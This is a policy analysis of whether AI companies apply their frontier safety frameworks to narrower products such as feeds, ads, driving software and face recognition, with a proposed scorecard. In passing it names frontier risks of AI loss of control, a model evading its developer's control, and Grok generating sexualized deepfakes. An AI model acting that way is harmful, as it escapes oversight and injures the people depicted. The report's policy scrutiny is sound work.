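# Do AI Companies Apply Their Frontier Safety Commitments to the Narrower AI Products They Sell?

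## What companies promised, and the products they already sell

Frontier safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their most capable general-purpose models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to hold a model back if they cannot reduce those risks. Most of the companies that made these promises also sell narrower AI products, or share an owner with a firm that does. These products include software that recommends videos, steers cars or identifies faces, and some have already led to court cases against their makers. Critics see carelessness with these products as a sign that companies will break their frontier promises once keeping them costs money. Others answer that social media feeds and possible bioweapons are different problems under different laws, and that a company can be lax about one and serious about the other.

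On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used both compulsively as a child. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Two weeks later, Meta published a new edition of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets out how it will find, limit and respond to severe risks from its frontier models. In the announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised to deploy models only when they met the framework's standards. Under the framework, staff rate each model by how far it could contribute to a catastrophe through cyberattack, chemical or biological weapons, or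 loss of human control. If the rating is high or critical, Meta may release the model only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Meta kept building new models while the litigation continued. In July it appealed the verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with nearly every US state. The original suit accused Meta of building its recommendation algorithms and other features to maximize the time children spent on the apps, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and an optional feed without personalization, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles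 with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). In October Meta launched models that it says can compete at the frontier, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). At the end of that month it settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial. Thousands of suits against social media companies were still pending, and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

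None of these cases tested whether Meta kept the promises in its frontier framework, which covers only frontier models and harms such as mass casualties. The jury considered one young woman's depression and anxiety.

### What the different products do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of text, code and images. It can then respond to almost any typed request, and often to speech and pictures, with text, a program or an image. If it can use a computer, it can also carry out a series of actions. The same model can tutor a child in fractions and troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. That breadth is why people worry about severe risks. Knowledge that helps a pharmacologist could also help someone grow a pathogen,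 and a model that works for hours on a computer might act against the wishes of the people running it. Developers want to catch such harms before they first occur, so their safety frameworks rely heavily on tests of what a model could do.

A recommender system has a much narrower function, which is to choose and order the posts, videos or advertisements each user sees. It uses a record of what the user has watched, liked and skipped, and a set of posts it might show. For each post, a typical system separately estimates the chance that the user will like it, comment on it or watch it to the end. It multiplies each chance by a weight the company's engineers have chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

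Suppose one post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, while another has 4 percent and 3 percent. If both actions have a weight of 1, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If a comment has a weight of 10, the second scores higher, 0.34 to 0.20. Much of what goes wrong in a feed starts with a decision like this about what to count, and the harm can build up over months without a visible failure at any one moment.

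Driving software takes in camera images, and in some cars radar or laser measurements, and outputs steering, braking and acceleration commands many times a second. A human driver remains responsible throughout when using driver assistance, but a driverless system doesn't need one. Errors tend to be immediately visible and confined to one place, as when a car misidentifies a parked truck and hits it. Driver assistance can also fail because the system works nearly all the time, so the driver may stop watching the road.

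Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists from other photographs. It produces a similarity score or a ranking of likely matches from a database. Someone must choose the score above which two faces count as the same person. If a police force sets this threshold low, it will get more matches but also more false ones, which can lead to wrongful arrests. Very accurate software creates a different risk, because its operator can track people around a city.

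Consumer chatbots and image generators are a borderline case. ChatGPT and Grok are products for the general public built on frontier models, so a company's frontier promises may cover the model but never mention the problems people complain about. Fortune (2026) reported that some countries had blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for producing sexualized deepfake images of women.

### How the promises arose

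In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have their models tested before release, including by outsiders, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to help users recognize AI-generated pictures and sound. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. The commitments did not set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

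METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced that idea the same year. It proposed that a company set thresholds in advance, meaning levels of capability or risk at which it must act, and write down what it would do on reaching them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and others followed, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes.

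The Seoul commitments made this a common promise. On May 21, 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments, including firms from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. Four more, including NVIDIA, joined later. The last additions to the UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are dated February 7, 2025. Companies that had not already published a safety framework were to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

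By METR's count, not all of them met that deadline. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen original signatories. Six of them are missing from METR's count: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of the six may have published something that METR did not class as a frontier safety policy.

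California has since made part of the promise law. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Each developer still describes its own thresholds, so it has a large say in what it must comply with. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point, requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

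### The eight paragraphs

The Seoul text groups eight numbered paragraphs under three aims: managing risk, being accountable for it and being open about it. In plain words, the companies promise the following.

- I. Assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should take in the setting in which people will use the model and how well the safeguards work.
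- II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company arrived at them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
- III. Explain how the company will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- IV. Lay down in advance what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
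- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and keep checking that the safeguards are good enough.
- VI. Give named roles inside the company the responsibility and the resources to carry it out.
- VII. Report publicly on progress, except where publication would raise risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
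- VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Paragraph IV matters most because it is the one that could keep a company from releasing a finished product. But it is only as strong as the thresholds in paragraph II, which each company sets for itself. According to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text names nobody to check and sets no penalty. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by saying that it involved no outsiders.

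Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Meta has already done. In the first version of its framework, which METR quotes, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold and that it could not make safe. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 version omits those words. A later passage allows Meta to continue development only once safeguards have reduced the risk, which has much the same effect if Meta reads it strictly. Other changes made the framework more demanding. In the first version, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. In the 2026 version, it is generally enough that the model could "substantially contribute" to one, and Meta now also assesses the risk of loss of control.

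### Who signed, and what else they sell

Eight of the companies that endorsed the Seoul commitments are the most useful to compare, and all eight have published frameworks. The last column of the table, based on METR's December 2025 comparison, shows whether each framework contained conditions for halting a model's deployment and for halting its development.

| Company | Ownership | Narrower products and chatbots | Conditions for halting deployment / development |
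|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publicly traded | Facebook and Instagram feeds, advertising, Meta AI chatbot | Yes / Yes |
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet | YouTube recommendations, Gemini chatbot; Alphabet also owns Waymo, which runs driverless cars | Yes / Yes |
| Microsoft | Publicly traded | Face recognition for cloud customers, LinkedIn feed, Copilot chatbot | Yes / Yes |
| Amazon | Publicly traded | Rekognition face recognition, shopping recommendations, Zoox driverless cars | Yes / No |
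| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026; now called SpaceXAI | Grok chatbot and image generator; SpaceX also owns the social network X and its feed | Yes / No |
| NVIDIA | Publicly traded | Driving software for carmakers | No / Yes |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | ChatGPT, including its image generator | Yes / Yes |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Claude chatbot | Yes / Yes |

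xAI has changed hands most recently. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The social network X came along with it, since xAI's holding company already owned both, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) explained. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, a step that the trade article *Following the merger* describes as the largest offering of its kind. The new name became official in July, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

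Tesla, which sells the best-known driver-assistance system, is a separate company from xAI and did not sign the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk runs both companies, and Fortune reported that Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI and sold it $430 million worth of battery equipment in 2025.

These ties affect how much we can learn about a promise from a product. Meta made the promise and runs the feed itself, while Google made the promise but its sister company Waymo runs the cars. xAI and Tesla are linked by Elon Musk and some shared money, so a lapse at Tesla is weaker evidence about xAI's frontier models than a lapse at Instagram is about Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell their frontier models, so they offer little to compare.

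For the rest, two questions are open. The first is whether a company applies the same standards, which would mean testing its feed or driving software before release, setting in advance the level of harm at which it will act, and letting outsiders check. The answer may reflect well on some companies, since safety regulators can force a carmaker to recall cars, and driverless cars may face stricter rules than any frontier model. The second question is what it means for the promise in paragraph IV when a company does not apply those standards. A company that kept a harmful feature because it made money might well keep a dangerous model for the same reason. But it might also have judged a slow, disputed harm to teenagers by a different standard from a possible epidemic, and still mean what it promised about the epidemic.

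## Which products the safety frameworks cover

Whether a safety framework applies to a product depends on which models and which harms the framework covers. Meta's framework does not cover the software that ranks Instagram's posts, because that software is not a frontier model. xAI's framework covers Grok but does not mention the sexualized images that Grok produced.

### The Seoul definition

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments limited them to frontier AI. At the end of the text, in AGORA's copy, they define this as very capable "general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many different tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They add that every mention of a model or system in the commitments refers only to frontier ones, so the limit applies to all eight paragraphs. In paragraph IV, for example, they promise not to deploy a model or system if they cannot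 keep its risks below their thresholds, but this promise does not cover a feed, a driving system or face recognition software.

The word "systems" does cover products built around a frontier model, such as ChatGPT. Because the definition says "match or exceed", it also covers a company that has only caught up with its rivals. But the comparison is always with the most advanced models of the day, so a model can drop out of the definition when competitors overtake it, even though it is no safer than when it was released.

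The focus on frontier models goes back to the White House commitments of July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where those commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models (ones that produce text, images or other content) more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, this meant the commitments did not require a company to test a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed this out within days. It added that the commitments also seemed to leave out narrow-purpose systems, which would be important to regulate too.

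The 2023 text covered more kinds of harm than the Seoul text. Companies agreed to check whether their models were biased or discriminatory or could help with weapons, and they agreed in general terms to protect children. The text applied to models more powerful than those on a list that included DALL-E 2, so it covered a powerful enough image generator even though it does only one kind of thing. In Seoul the companies reaffirmed some of these commitments, including research on societal risks from frontier models, but they applied the new and stronger ones, the thresholds and the promise to halt, only to severe risks.

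### How four companies word it

Each company then wrote its own definition. Meta applies its framework to a "general-purpose generative AI model" that is highly capable, new or substantially modified, and intended for deployment. The model must also meet at least one further condition, on either computation or capability. It meets the computation condition if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. It meets the capability condition if it is likely to be more capable in one of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. In 2026 Meta closed a gap in the 2025 version, which required a model to exceed the most advanced models and so could have excluded one that only matched them.

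Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that "display significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks, and come near or exceed the abilities of other Google models. Since Google compares its models with each other, its best model would still be covered even if rivals were far ahead. xAI (2026) applies its framework to "frontier AI models, such as Grok" but does not define that term.

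OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of the framework's capability thresholds, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the corresponding risks. A group of OpenAI leaders decides doubtful cases. The rule does not require the model to be general-purpose, which matters because a narrow product can still contribute to a severe risk. If OpenAI built a specialized model that could only design viruses, the framework could well cover it, whereas the same model at Meta would not meet the definition.

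OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 edition of its safety framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

| Text | Models covered | Main harms covered |
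|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Generative models more powerful than any then released | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias and discrimination |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Severe risks, with thresholds set by each company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Any deployment that might reach a capability threshold | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
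| Meta, April 2026 | General-purpose generative models that meet a capability or computation test | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Google, April 2026 | Models with significant generality, near or above Google's others | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Frontier AI models, such as Grok" | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

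These limits apply to models, so a narrower product can be covered if its maker builds a frontier model into it. Meta counts wide release inside its own products as a form of deployment, so its framework would cover a frontier model that ran inside Instagram. xAI says it may evaluate a model again if a new integration materially raises risk, which could apply if it used Grok to choose posts on X. Meta would check the Instagram model for help with weapons and cyberattacks and for loss of control, but it would not have to check whether the model caused teenagers to lose sleep.

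### Meta's four tests for a harm

Meta explains more fully than the others how it decides which harms belong in its framework. It includes a risk only if the risk passes all four of these tests:

- **Plausible.** Meta can trace a chain of causes leading to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic.** The effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
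- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or the effects become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Meta then acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet the framework's criteria, for example because they unfold gradually or someone can partly remedy them. It still calls these harms serious, but leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework.

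Meta's framework mentions one of those other processes, a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company. But the framework's thresholds, and the detailed public reports Meta promises on its tests and safeguards, are for frontier models.

OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of Meta's framework informed its own criteria, and most of the wording is nearly identical. OpenAI adds a requirement that a risk be measurable. Unlike Meta, it also quantifies severity, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

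### A trillion parameters and still not a frontier model

Meta's advertising software shows how these rules work in practice. On its engineering blog, Meta describes its Adaptive Ranking Model, which helps choose which ads people see and has run on Instagram since late 2025. Meta calls the model "LLM-scale", meaning comparable in scale to a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. It can have on the order of a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Among the users Meta targeted, the ad click rate rose by 5 percent and conversions, such as purchases, rose by 3 percent.

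Much of that size comes from lookup tables. Ranking models work largely with identifiers, such as those for a particular user or advertiser, and the tables store a row of numbers for each one. To score an ad, the software fetches the rows it needs and combines them. Meta reports that the tables approached a terabyte and no longer fit on a single chip. A language model uses its parameters mainly to process text on any subject, so the same number of parameters gives it a much wider range of abilities.

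The ranking model falls outside Meta's definition of Frontier AI because it is neither general-purpose nor generative. It estimates how likely someone is to respond to an ad, and it cannot write a letter or plan an experiment. It does meet the requirements that a model be new and built to be deployed. Meta can exclude it without considering its capability in biology or how much computation went into it.

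The model would probably not meet the computation test anyway, although Meta hasn't published a training figure. Meta compares the model's workload to the roughly ten billion operations a leading language model performs per token (a word or part of one). If scoring one ad takes that many operations, and learning from one takes three times as many, a common rule of thumb, Meta would have to train the model on about 3.3 × 10^15 ads to reach 10^26 operations. That is about 1.1 million ads for each of three billion users. These assumptions could be far off, but a larger training run would not make the model general-purpose.

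Suppose Meta dropped the definition and considered only the harm. The ranking model might learn which people click on fake investment schemes and show them more of those ads.

This scenario is plausible in Meta's sense, since engineers could simulate it with test accounts and known scams. It is debatable whether the scenario is catastrophic, because the total losses could be very large but Meta doesn't say how large they would have to be. The scenario clearly fails the net new test, which requires an outcome that nobody can bring about without general-purpose AI. The ranking model isn't general-purpose AI, so any harm it causes is possible without general-purpose AI. The scenario would most likely fail the last test too, because the losses would build up one victim at a time and Meta could remove the advertisers and retrain the model, even if many victims never got their money back.

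The net new test excludes much more than this example suggests. It rules out every harm that social media feeds, advertising systems and face recognition already cause, however large, because those harms occur without a frontier model.

Meta's framework does cover some fraud, because its catastrophic cybersecurity outcomes include large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from scams. The scenario it describes includes automating "victim targeting". The framework would apply if a criminal gang used a frontier model to pick out victims on a large enough scale, but not if the ranking model delivered the gang's ads to the same people. Although the result for the victims would be the same, there is a reason to treat the cases differently. Meta can take down an ad but may have no control over how a gang uses a model, particularly if Meta has published the weights.

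### Manipulation

The frameworks come closest to covering what feeds do in their sections on manipulation. Google has a threshold for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", making severe harm more likely. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

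Google's manipulation threshold does not cover YouTube's recommender system, although its wording, read alone, might seem to. A viewer interacts with the recommender hundreds of times a week, and each choice affects what it offers next. But Google's framework covers only models with significant generality, and the recommender can only rank videos. Google also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that a hostile person or group uses the model to cause harm. When the recommender keeps someone watching, it is doing what Google built it to do. Finally, Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, and YouTube's recommendations were already part of that world. In practice, the threshold is for something like a chatbot that a political operative uses to talk thousands of people out of voting.

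However, Google accepts that a frontier framework can cover a slow harm. It recommends only moderate security for models at this threshold, partly because manipulation does damage at a "lower velocity" and society can defend itself. Under Meta's rules, that slowness would be a reason to exclude the risk entirely.

In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI rated models on how persuasive they were, alongside risks such as cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, so a sufficiently persuasive model could have been held back. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 and said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

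OpenAI gave two reasons in its framework for not tracking persuasion. Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The definition counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a model that swung an election might not meet it even if everyone agreed that the damage was serious. The second reason is weaker, because OpenAI tracks dangerous biological capabilities even though biological weapons also need a response from society. Its own plan for the most dangerous of those capabilities includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

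The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made a similar objection in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that persuasion often needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the highest threshold in the old version of the framework, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see why a model that could do this would pose no severe risk.

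xAI's position is less clear. xAI names harmful manipulation as one of four primary risk domains and takes the term from the EU code of practice. Its framework then has separate passages on how it addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but none on manipulation.

### Where California and the EU draw the line

The law largely follows the companies' choices about which models to cover. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Meta's ranking model would fall outside this definition for the same reason that it falls outside Meta's own.

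California's threshold for catastrophic harm is much lower than OpenAI's. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate cases of depression over ten years would not qualify. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

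The EU's AI Act also uses generality as its first test. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Under the European Commission's guidelines on these rules, a model that can only transcribe speech, for example, is not a general-purpose model even if its training used more computation than the guidelines' usual threshold.

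The EU's code of practice covers more harms. It requires companies that sign to assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to consider other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. These companies therefore can't leave out manipulation simply because it is gradual. The code still doesn't cover feeds, which the EU regulates separately under its Digital Services Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

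Because of these differences, OpenAI now has two frameworks. It published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI explains that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computation thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the older framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but it has signed the EU code and must still assess manipulation in its most capable models under that code.

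### Is the narrow scope reasonable?

The companies defend their narrow scope mainly on practical grounds. Meta wants its framework to cover risks that it can simulate and test, so that it can base decisions on evidence. This makes sense for a frontier model, because biologists can test before release whether it would help a novice make a pathogen, and Meta can hold it back before anyone is hurt. But a social media feed's effects depend on who uses it and for how long, so even thorough testing before launch might reveal little.

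OpenAI argues that setting a high bar for which risks its framework covers gives the worst dangers the attention they deserve. This argument has some merit, because a rule to stop if a system can't be made safe is easier to keep when it applies to a few extreme cases. If the rule covered every harm a large company might do, staff would soon get used to granting exceptions.

Both arguments are reasons to test feeds differently, such as through experiments with small groups of users and monitoring over months, but not reasons to leave feeds without thresholds of their own. Companies already run experiments like these. Meta, for example, detected a 3 percent rise in conversions from its new ranking model. Depression is harder to measure than purchases, but a company that can measure the commercial effect of a ranking change that precisely could also set a limit on, for example, how much late-night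 use by children it will accept.

The less charitable explanation is that companies limited the frameworks' scope to protect their own revenue. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and its framework leaves out the software that sells the ads and the gradual harms that people most often blame on its feeds. Having to halt a harmful ranking model could cost Meta far more than delaying its next chatbot would.

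Companies with different businesses mostly set similar limits on what their safety frameworks cover, which suggests that revenue doesn't explain those limits. Anthropic had no feed and no advertising when it published the first of these policies in 2023, yet it also limited the policy to catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also cover their own main products, since frontier models are most of what they sell. Outside experts also saw a case for treating frontier models separately. CNAS called them an important category to regulate, though it warned about the narrow systems left out.

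OpenAI's use of Meta's criteria is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had no social feed or advertising business of its own to protect in April 2025. But it took the criteria from a company that did, and the same revision removed persuasion, a risk that applies directly to chatbots, which were OpenAI's main business.

Self-interest is a better explanation for some of the details, especially Meta's exclusion of gradual harms. Google has a threshold for manipulation, whose effects are also slow, so a framework can cover gradual harms. In the same document, Meta lists emerging dangers it is studying for possible inclusion, and one is a loss of human oversight that future models could cause gradually as society comes to rely on AI. But Meta leaves the slow harms of its current products to processes for which the framework sets no thresholds.

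That doesn't prove that Meta chose the wording to protect its advertising, because its staff may have written the rules with bioweapons in mind. Either way, the framework never covered the feed, so a harmful feed cannot breach it. Any criticism of Meta on this point has to be about the standards it applies to the feed outside the framework.

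## How to test a product against the same standards

Outsiders can ask whether a company treats a feed or a driving system with the same care as a frontier model, even if the company's safety framework does not cover that product. They can draw their questions from the Seoul commitments, because most of the eight paragraphs describe steps that the maker of any risky product could take.

### Seven questions from the Seoul text

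| Question | Seoul paragraph | What earns a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company assess the risk before launch and afterwards? | I | Tests or trials before release, and monitoring for as long as people use the product |
| Did it set thresholds in advance? | II | A written level of harm or capability at which the company must act |
| Did it tie safeguards to the thresholds? | III | A statement of which safeguards apply at which level |
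| Is there a condition under which it would withhold the product? | IV | Stated circumstances in which it will not launch the product, or will withdraw it |
| Is someone responsible, with enough resources? | VI | A named role or team with the staff and authority to delay a launch |
| Does the company report publicly? | VII | Regular reports that give results as well as policies |
| Do outsiders take part? | VIII | People outside the company examine the product or the company's adherence to its own rules |

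In each row, "risk" means the risk that the product itself poses. For driving software, that risk is a crash, and testers don't need to check whether the software can help someone make bioweapons.

The table has no row for paragraph V, the promise to keep investing in risk management, because outsiders can rarely see what a company spends on it. The question about outsiders sets a higher standard than paragraph VIII, which doesn't require a company to involve them.

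In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies may base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, or the setting in which people use the system. A carmaker could therefore set a threshold for serious crashes per million miles, and a company that runs a social media feed could set one for the share of children using it at 2 a.m.

Each answer is yes, partly or no, and counts as one point, half a point or nothing. A company gets "partly" if it tests a product before launch but not afterwards, or if it promises "appropriate action" at a threshold without saying what that action is. The questions overlap somewhat. A company without thresholds can't tie safeguards to them, so it loses two points for one omission. This double penalty seems acceptable because the promise to halt also depends on the thresholds, but it is a reason to publish all seven answers along with the total.

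### Voluntary and compelled measures

Each "yes" or "partly" also needs a label of "voluntary" or "compelled", because only a safeguard the company chose is much evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model it could legally release. A safeguard ordered by a court protects users equally well.

California's Senate Bill 53 has made the label harder to assign. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A company that starts doing these things today is obeying the law, but Anthropic published its first policy voluntarily, more than two years before the law took effect. The label should therefore depend on what the law required when the company adopted the measure.

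The EU code of practice is a borderline case between voluntary and compelled measures. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the Act. A measure taken under the code should count as compelled if the Act would have required something similar. Settlement terms, such as Meta's default two-hour limit for teenagers, should also count as compelled.

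Companies sometimes adopt a safeguard because they expect a law or hope to prevent one. Such safeguards still count as voluntary in this test. This favors the companies, but outsiders can rarely prove the motive.

The label matters. Suppose the law requires a company to assess risks and publish reports for both its frontier model and its feed.

| Question | Frontier model | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, compelled | Yes, compelled |
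| Thresholds | Yes, voluntary | No |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Yes, voluntary | No |
| Condition for withholding | Yes, voluntary | No |
| Responsibility and resources | Yes, voluntary | Yes, voluntary |
| Public reporting | Yes, compelled | Yes, compelled |
| Outsiders | No | No |

The company scores 6 of 7 on the model and 3 of 7 on the feed. Without the two compelled measures on each side, the scores are 4 and 1. The difference is still three points, but by this count the company does a quarter as much for its feed as for its model, not half as much as it first seemed.

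Subtracting the safeguards required by law may be unfair to this company, which might have assessed the risks of its feed without a law. We can't know, so it is fairer to drop those two questions than to treat them as failures. That gives 4 of 5 for the model and 1 of 5 for the feed. The feed's 3 of 7 is the relevant score for a parent who wants to know how well the company protects a child, while the 1 of 5 is more relevant to judging the company's sincerity. If regulators required every safeguard on a product, as they might for a driverless car, we couldn't use those safeguards to judge sincerity, however safe the product was.

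### The same procedure or equal protection

A critic could demand that a company put its feed through the same procedure as its frontier model, with a long evaluation before every release. Compliance would be easy to check, and the company would have little room for excuses. But engineers adjust a feed's ranking often, and delaying every change for months would also delay the ones that make the feed safer.

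The alternative is to demand equal protection, meaning safeguards that reduce each product's risks equally well, with effort proportional to the possible harm. Lawmakers use this standard for frontier models. The California legislature writes in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Companies that sign the EU code accept a similar principle. They also recognize that a developer may reach "equal or superior" safety by other, more efficient means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the code.

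Proportion is hard to apply because two products can have the same expected harm and still need different safeguards. Suppose 100 million people use a driving feature, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being seriously injured by it. The expected harm is 100 injuries a year. A frontier model with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that injures a million people would also have an expected harm of 100 injuries a year.

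The maker of the driving feature can monitor the feature's risk by counting injuries. If the injuries are independent, the count in most years will fall between about 80 and 120. If a software update doubled the risk, the company would see about 50 injuries in the next three months instead of the expected 25, and could withdraw the update. It would learn much less from testing before launch, because it should expect only 0.01 injuries in a year-long trial with 10,000 drivers.

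If the model's developer has estimated the risk correctly, the chance of ten years without an attack is 99.9 percent. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99 percent, so ten years without an attack would hardly help the developer tell which estimate was right. If an attack did happen, that evidence would come only after a million people had been hurt. The developer therefore has to do most of its work before release, by testing what the model can do.

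A company can earn a yes on risk assessment in different ways. For driving software, good monitoring and quick corrections can make up for some of what testing before launch would miss. But the company still needs to set a threshold for how many injuries are too many, which is easier to do when injuries are being counted.

Feeds fit neither pattern well. Suppose a feed causes serious depression at the same one-in-a-million rate, and one user in 10,000 would develop it each year anyway. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 cases without the feed and 10,100 with it. The number of cases would vary by about 100 from year to year by chance alone, so the company could easily miss the harm. It would have to look for earlier signs, such as lost sleep, and test whether the feed causes them by giving some users a different feed.

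A company can also abuse the idea of proportion, because if it gets to choose the risk estimate, it can justify almost any level of care. Nobody knows that the risk of an attack is one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the expected harm would fall from 100 injuries to 1, and the same reasoning would justify spending far more on the driving feature. The test therefore uses the same seven questions for every product and lets the form of a good answer vary, rather than calculating each product's expected harm. A company that claims its lighter procedure protects people just as well should have to provide evidence.

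### What two earlier scorecards teach

Researchers have scored AI companies on their promises about AI in general or about frontier models, but not on narrower products such as their feeds or cars. One team broke the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company paid outsiders for finding flaws. It scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using only public evidence. For indicators about a particular model, it assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

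The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed a year later than the first companies. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

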